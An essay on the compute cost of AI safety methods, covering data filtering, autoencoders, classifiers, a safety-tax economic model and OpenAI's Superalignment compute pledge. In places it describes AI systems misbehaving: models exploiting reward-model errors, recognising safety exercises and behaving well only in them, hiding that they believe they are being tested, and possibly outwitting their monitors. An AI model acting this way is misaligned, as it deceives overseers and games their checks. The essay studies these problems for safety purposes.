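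The filter used a much larger share of chip time. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, training would have taken about 22,000 chip-hours, so filtering used 13% as much chip time. During filtering, the chips averaged less than 1% of their peak speed. They may have sat idle during the keyword search, which runs on ordinary processors, so a developer could do it on cheaper machines. Anyone who reserved chips based on the 0.83% figure would have reserved far too few.

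The compute needed to run a filter depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model being trained, so it becomes a smaller share of training compute as models grow. Scaled up to DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens, the filter would need about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.07% of V3's pretraining compute. Scaling up the filter's chip-hours instead gives about 3% of V3's pretraining chip-hours, or $155,000 at DeepSeek's rental rate.

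Filtering lowered the average score on two versions of a test of weapons-related biology from 39.7% to 30.5%, where guessing scores 25%. The average on general tests didn't fall. Earlier safeguards for open-weight models typically failed within a few hundred steps of further training, but the filtered models still did poorly after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. That attack took only 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $100 to rent. An attacker with $10,000 could train for 100 times as long, and O'Brien and colleagues don't show what would happen. They also found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user supplies in the prompt.

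More precise filters may work better. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares removing whole documents with removing individual tokens, using medical knowledge as the target. For the largest models tested, removing documents made training about 30 times less compute-efficient in the filtered subject, while removing tokens made it more than 7,000 times less efficient. If training compute grew fivefold each year, a developer would need about two years to make up the first loss and five and a half years to make up the second. Both methods became more effective as training compute increased. These figures apply only to developers who use the filtered text, since anyone who wants the capability can train on the original.

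### Sparse autoencoders and what followed

Interpretability research can cost far more. A model's activations at each layer are a list of thousands of numbers, and most researchers have believed that each number mixes many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate them. It represents the list as a combination of a few features, chosen from millions, and then reconstructs the original numbers from them. If it works, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a place or a type of coding error.

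Anthropic's interpretability team applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The researchers didn't know how many features the model had but thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding them all. They wrote that finding every feature in every layer would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train the underlying models".

An invented example shows how autoencoders can need so much compute. The 200-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and represents each token with 8,000 numbers per layer. An autoencoder with 10 million features needs about 8,000 parameters per feature to detect it and another 8,000 to reconstruct the activations, or 160 billion in total. Eighty autoencoders, one per layer, together have 64 times as many parameters as the model. Training them on a thousandth as much text as the model takes about 6.4% of the model's training compute.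 With 100 times as many features, it takes 6.4 times the model's training compute. More efficient software could skip some of this work, because only a few features are active at a time.

In the simplest designs, almost all the compute goes into finding a feature, and using it afterwards takes very little. Checking for one feature takes 16,000 operations per token, as many as a linear probe.

When researchers replace a layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the model gets worse at predicting text. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a collection of forum posts, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that a single autoencoder hurt the model about as much as cutting its training compute to less than a tenth or even a hundredth. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that this seemed true but it is hard to find the right scaling curve for converting the damage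 into compute. He still thought autoencoders could be useful.

Google DeepMind's team then moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda and seven colleagues, describes a shift to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress with experiments. Anthropic's team made a similar change, which Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, because a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult and current models had created more urgent work. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Even if a classifier that reads only text costs little to run, it could miss what such a model is doing.

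*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method for translating activations into ordinary language. The method trains two copies of a model together. One describes an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

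The compute required depends on how many activations someone wants to read. The describing model is as large as the original, so a 100-token description takes about 100 times as much compute as the token it describes. Describing every token would add about 10,000% to the compute used for inference, while describing one in a thousand would add 10%. An auditor who examines 10,000 activations needs only a million tokens of description, the same number as a single attempt in the evaluation budgeted earlier. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

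The search for features may also be unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that most individual neurons in modern networks are understandable without a second network to separate them. If he is right, researchers could avoid most of the cost of training autoencoders. He calls the claim a working hypothesis, and his most detailed evidence comes from image models.

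### One-off costs and costs per token

A filter or a set of autoencoders takes the same amount of compute however many people use the model, while a classifier uses more with every token. Training the 200-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a filter that uses 0.83% of that would take 10²³ FLOP. The 10-billion-parameter classifier uses 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, so its total compute would exceed the filter's after 5 trillion tokens, which a popular model could process in less than a week.

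The next table gives each technique's share of all the compute used to train and run the model. It assumes that a full search for features takes as much compute as training the model, and it leaves out the compute used to train the classifier and the probe.

| Technique | After 100 billion tokens | After 10 trillion | After 1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
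| Classifier on every token | 0.02% | 1.3% | 4.9% |
| Probe, then classifier on 5.5% of tokens | 0.001% | 0.07% | 0.3% |
| Full search for features | 100% | 75% | 2.9% |

A small developer whose model has few users can therefore afford a large classifier but not an expensive research project. For a very popular model, even a search that doubles the cost of training eventually costs less than the classifier. But the developer has to pay for the search before the model earns any revenue, and may have to repeat much of the work for the next model. Research on that scale would also leave less of the safety teams' compute for other projects.

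The developer of an open-weight model doesn't pay to run a classifier, but anyone who downloads the model can leave the classifier out, whereas they would have to retrain the model to undo a training-data filter.

### Methods that improve with compute

A low running cost isn't necessarily an advantage if the technique stops working on more capable models. Jesse Hoogland, a safety researcher, argues that solutions to AI safety should get better as developers use more compute on them. He calls this the "sweet lesson" and derives it from computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods which exploit growing compute eventually beat methods built on human expertise. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue about an answer, and a longer debate should give the judge more reason to trust the result.

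Extra compute helps only if it moves the method towards a safe result. Developers often train models against a reward model, which imitates human ratings. With enough training, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, because the model being trained learns to exploit errors in the score. Larger reward models reduce the problem. Hoogland therefore wants theorists to work out what each method would produce with unlimited compute, and experimenters to check whether real systems meet the theory's conditions.

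Stephen McAleer makes the stronger claim that safe superintelligence requires high-compute alignment. Noam Brown presented the case on McAleer's behalf, and disagreed with parts of it, in *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, a talk for the safety organisation FAR.AI. McAleer argues that a little safety training at the end isn't enough for a model that has had a large amount of reinforcement learning, because the model may learn to recognise the safety exercises and behave well only in them. He also expects capable models to outsmart small monitors eventually.

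His alternative is to train a strong grader by having it compete with another model, which produces attempts at a task that look successful but cheat. The grader learns to detect these attempts. Developers would then use it throughout reinforcement learning and to monitor the finished model. This training requires tasks where someone can establish whether cheating occurred, and the grader might not work as well on other tasks.

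Brown agreed that more capable models make alignment harder, but he didn't think reinforcement learning had created a fundamentally different problem. He also thought a smaller, weaker model might be able to monitor a larger one, because monitoring is the easier task.

Results from Anthropic's classifiers lend some support to both McAleer and Brown. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data and found that larger ones caught more jailbreaks, as McAleer would expect. But a classifier built on Haiku, combined with a probe that uses little compute, protects the larger Sonnet well, as Brown would expect. Those tests involved people trying to misuse a model, whereas McAleer worries about a model that tries to deceive its own monitor, which may be much harder to stop.

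A developer can use a larger monitor as its main model grows without increasing the percentage overhead. If training compute grows fivefold a year and model size grows with the square root of compute, as Chinchilla's rule implies, models become about 2.2 times larger each year. A monitor with 10 billion parameters that starts at 5% of the main model's size would be 1% of it after two years. The developer could then run a monitor with 50 billion parameters for the same 5% overhead.

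### The case for cheap methods

A safety technique only helps if developers use it. The leading companies might accept a 24% overhead for their most capable models, but a company that is short of chips or trying to catch up has a strong reason to leave the technique out. The history of Constitutional Classifiers suggests that even a developer committed to safety finds that much overhead hard to accept.

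Suppose one method prevents 90% of misuse in the models that use it but is adopted only by developers with 40% of the market, while a cheaper method prevents 50% but reaches 90% of the market. If misuse is spread evenly across the market, the first prevents 36% of all misuse and the second 45%. If most of the danger comes from the few most capable models, the expensive method is better, provided their developers adopt it. Cheap methods matter more for abilities that weaker models already have or will soon acquire. In cybersecurity, for example, open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about half a year.

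Methods that are cheap to run also need to be easy to copy. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtering code and models, so another developer could skip much of the work of building a filter. A small company would find it harder to reproduce Anthropic's classifiers, even at 1% overhead, because it would have to generate the training data and pay for its own red-teaming.

### The safety tax as an economic model

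Economists call the extra cost of a safe system over an equally capable unsafe one a safety tax. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model of how this tax affects companies in a race. Each company buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β

safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

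Safety here means the odds that the company doesn't cause a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90% chance of not causing one. A and B measure how productive the company is at each kind of work, while α and β measure how quickly extra compute helps. θ, the most important number, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. A company's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. The winner gets a fixed prize if nobody causes a disaster, but if any company does, every company incurs a penalty.

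In the model, if companies are identical, more expensive compute makes the world safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and cheaper compute leads a company to double the compute it uses for both performance and safety. Its odds of avoiding disaster are then multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). If θ is 0.5, odds of 9 to 1 rise to 10.7 to 1, which raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 90% to 91.5%. If θ is 1.5, the odds fall to 7.6 to 1 and the chance falls to 88.3%. In the full model, companies also change how they divide their compute between performance and safety, but the threshold stays the same.

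The evidence on θ is mixed. Anthropic's classifiers became much cheaper while the models they guarded became more capable, and data filtering works better at larger scale. Both suggest a low θ for protection against misuse. If McAleer is right that capable models will outsmart small monitors, θ could be high for controlling the models themselves. With a high θ, the model predicts that safety will decline as compute gets cheaper each year, unless something else changes.

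Better techniques raise A. A new method that gives the same protection for a twenty-fourth of the compute, roughly the reduction from 23.7% to 1%, has the same effect as multiplying A by 24^α, or about 5 when α is 0.5. Companies could then become much safer without spending more, although they might move some of the saved compute to performance.

Jensen and colleagues also found that a large enough subsidy to one company makes disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can do harm by pushing rivals to skimp on safety. Even helping the more safety-conscious company can increase the risk if its competitor is only slightly less careful.

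These results depend on strong assumptions. Compute is the only input, so the model leaves out researchers, data and ideas. Companies choose their spending once, know one another's productivity and can't leave the race. The prize doesn't grow with performance, although a real company earns more from a better AI model. The authors assume that safety improves with compute along a smooth curve, and acknowledge that there is much less evidence for this than for performance. They couldn't solve the model algebraically, so they tested their claims on many combinations of numbers. The results are therefore patterns found in simulations, not mathematical proofs.

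In a plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen concludes that just changing the price of compute doesn't look like an especially promising way to improve safety. He thinks a discount for companies that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

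## OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute for alignment

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a research team called Superalignment to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team and wrote the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They worded its best-known promise in two ways. Near the top, they wrote that OpenAI was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, they wrote that OpenAI would devote this 20% to superintelligence alignment "over the next four years".

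People soon began describing the pledge without its exact qualifications. Leike himself wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post described the pledge as a fifth of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", wording that could include chips it had not yet received.

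### Four readings

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team didn't know what the promise meant either. A person familiar with the team's work said nobody ever explained whether it was 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1–2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

If OpenAI's capacity grows steadily and triples every year, it is 3⁴ = 81 times larger after four years. OpenAI's total compute over that period is then (81 − 1) ÷ ln 3, or about 73 times what the July 2023 chips could do in one year. The table uses that one-year output as its unit. The third row assumes that orders OpenAI had already placed would triple its capacity by July 2024.

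| Reading | Compute for alignment over four years | Share of all compute over four years | Share of capacity in July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the 2023 chips each year | 0.2 | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| 20% of the 2023 chips each year | 0.8 | 1.1% | 0.25% |
| 20% of the chips in use or on order in 2023 | 2.2 | 3% | 0.7% |
| 20% of all compute, including later growth | 14.6 | 20% | 20% |

The largest figure is 73 times the smallest. The words "to date" are evidence against the interpretation in the last row, though most people probably understood the promise that way.

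"Secured" is also vague. OpenAI rents nearly all of its chips, so the word must cover rented capacity, but it could mean only the chips already running or everything under contract.

Under the narrowest reading, OpenAI could keep its promise with an even smaller share of its compute by delaying. If it gave 1% of its 2023 capacity in each of the first three years, it would have to give the remaining 17% in the fourth. By the start of that year its capacity would be 27 times larger, so the 17% would take up only 0.6% of its chips. But the team would then get most of its compute in the last year it had to solve the problem.

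Even a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 chips was a lot of compute for one research team. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024, after fourfold growth in a year. Projecting that rate back to July 2023 gives about 48,000, and a fifth of that is roughly 10,000. Over four years, 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would deliver 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 24 times the training compute of GPT-4. At $2 per chip-hour, they would cost $700 million, or $175 million a year.

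### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. Sutskever had just left, and Leike resigned two days later. Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its compute came through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget meetings.

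Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman and the company rehired him. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

This is good evidence of a large shortfall, since six accounts agree with one another and with what Leike said under his own name. We can't calculate the size of the shortfall from it, because none of Kahn's sources, who stayed anonymous out of fear for their jobs or equity, gave a figure in chip-hours. It also doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke its promise. If the promise allowed OpenAI to leave most of the compute until the fourth year, the company has until July 2027 to deliver it.

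### OpenAI's response

OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI's safety work had to keep improving "to match the stakes of each new model". They put more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones.

That summer five US senators asked OpenAI, in a letter from the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, what steps it was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research or, if it wasn't doing so, what percentage it did dedicate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would uphold its promise over multiple years, as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. He added that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company, not one team. He didn't say how much compute those efforts had received.

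The announcement partly supports Kwon, because Sutskever and Leike wrote that they expected "many teams to contribute". But they reserved the compute for superintelligence alignment, and said the new team's work was in addition to OpenAI's existing efforts to make models like ChatGPT safer. If those efforts count, OpenAI can meet part of the pledge with work it was already doing.

The 2023 base date makes the broader version easy to meet. A fifth of the original chips for four years comes to about 40,000 H100-years. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s and used about half of its compute for R&D. If it used 5% of that half for safety work of any kind, it would reach the four-year total in 11 months. Kwon's statement could therefore turn out to be true even though the Superalignment team got very little.

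### What a checkable pledge would state

A better promise would settle these questions in advance.

| Item | OpenAI's pledge | A version an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Compute "secured to date" | A stated number of H100-equivalents on a stated date, or a share of each quarter's total |
| Unit | "Compute" | H100-equivalent hours used, with the conversion rate for each type of chip |
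| Timing | "Over the next four years" | A minimum for every quarter |
| Training or inference | Not stated | All research computing, including inference, with monitoring of products reported separately |
| What counts | Superintelligence alignment | A written definition, with examples of projects on either side of the line |
| Verification | None | An outside auditor with access to the company's records |

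*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could produce such figures. The company would log each job's chip-hours, chip type, owner and other details, such as the data used. It would then convert the hours to a common unit, sort the jobs into categories and estimate how many chips sat idle. It would publish the totals every two weeks or so, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen non-capabilities projects, and an outside auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel where false reports carry penalties, starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires.

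In their invented example, 64% of a company's compute goes to capabilities research, 4% to other research, 4% to classifiers that check for misuse and 21% to serving customers, while 7% sits idle. The company could truthfully say that it uses 4% of its compute for safety research, 6% of its research compute for safety, or 8% of its compute for safety of all kinds.

The hardest part is deciding what counts as alignment work. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". An auditor can verify how many chip-hours a job used, but its purpose may be a matter of opinion. Training on human feedback, for example, makes a model both safer and more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose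 of pacing?*, propose counting doubtful cases as capabilities work, because companies will relabel projects if they can. They also propose ignoring activities that use little compute, to avoid arguments over projects that barely affect the total.

Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. If they mean 6% of all compute, that error is small enough to check a limit on capabilities research, but it is larger than the 4% for other research in their example. An auditor would need a more precise method to enforce a small minimum share of compute for safety.

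### Shares that companies have published

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 6% of its AI R&D compute went to safety work between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) adds that Anthropic considers this estimate conservative. The estimate leaves out work that improves both safety and capabilities, and the compute used to run safety classifiers.

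This figure is much more informative than OpenAI's pledge because it states its dates, denominator and exclusions. But it covers only eight days, and a single large training run could change the share from one week to the next. Anthropic also measured it itself, though *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures.

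Anthropic's 6% is probably more compute than OpenAI's 20%. Anthropic had the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025. If it used half of them for R&D, as OpenAI did, 6% of that half would be about 36,000, more than three times the roughly 10,000 in a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 chips. The comparison doesn't show which company cares more about safety, since Anthropic's figure comes three years later, when both companies had far more chips.

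In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to compute, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). This compute is used for ongoing monitoring rather than research, so it doesn't fulfil the promise. It is also only about 17% of total compute once the monitoring is included (0.2 ÷ 1.2).

### Other proposals

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024). A share of the budget grows with the company, and a team can spend it on chips or staff. It would also require far more money than OpenAI's promise. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and a third of that is $1.7 billion, ten times the yearly value of a fifth of its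 2023 chips.

A more recent proposal, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), would have companies commit 25% of their compute to safety once models reach 205 on Epoch AI's capability index, and more after that. The 25% is based on nuclear power plants, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of capital costs. The trigger is based on the assumption that danger doubles with every five points. The costliest nuclear accident did about $700 billion of damage and the 2026 Binance hack $3–6 billion, a gap of seven or eight doublings. Counting up from the post's score of 169 for GPT-6 Astra, that puts the trigger at roughly 204 to 208. ptd acknowledges that this is heavily simplified. One advantage of a capability trigger over a four-year period is that the commitment takes effect sooner if progress speeds up.

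A company also has to take the compute from somewhere. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Taking chips from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time, but it also delays better products. Which source is better therefore depends on how much customers would gain from those products. When the extra compute comes from customers, it is better in Gan's baseline to spend more of it early, the opposite of leaving most of it to the fourth year. In a scenario that starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe, doing so lowers the chance to 51%.

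Gan also finds that committing to a fixed share before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside, unless the research also advances capabilities. The percentages depend on assumptions about how compute turns into safety knowledge, which nobody has measured. The finding about timing is more useful for designing a pledge than the risk estimates are.

### People, ideas and chips

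Compute may be the wrong thing to promise if safety research mostly lacks people or ideas. When Anthropic published its 6% figure, it cautioned that safety research often needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't represent the company's whole safety effort. For example, a researcher who finds a flaw in a monitoring scheme by thinking about it uses almost no compute.

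A formula for AI research in general gives a sense of the trade-off. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If safety research works the same way, ten times the compute with the same staff gives only 10^0.45, or 2.8 times, the progress. The best split of a budget is then 55% for labour and 45% for compute, so $175 million a year of compute should be matched with about $214 million of labour, or 214 researchers at $1 million each. The Superalignment team had about 25 people when it ended. By this estimate, it had far too few people to make good use of 20% of OpenAI's 2023 capacity, and the best amount of compute for a team that size would have been a little over 2%.

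But the team asked for more chips than it got, and one of Kahn's sources said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. Researchers outside AI companies have tighter limits on compute. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* offers researchers free use of 80 A100 chips, because useful safety research often requires cutting-edge models that many of them can't afford to run. At 16-bit peak speed, 80 A100s equal about 25 H100s.

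OpenAI's plan also depended on building an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, which Sutskever and Leike wanted to run on "vast amounts of compute". This was speculative in 2023, but by August 2026 Claude was leading about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February, according to 凤凰网. If AI systems can do safety research equally well, a team of 25 could use far more compute than the formula gives, though people would still have to judge whether the results were right.
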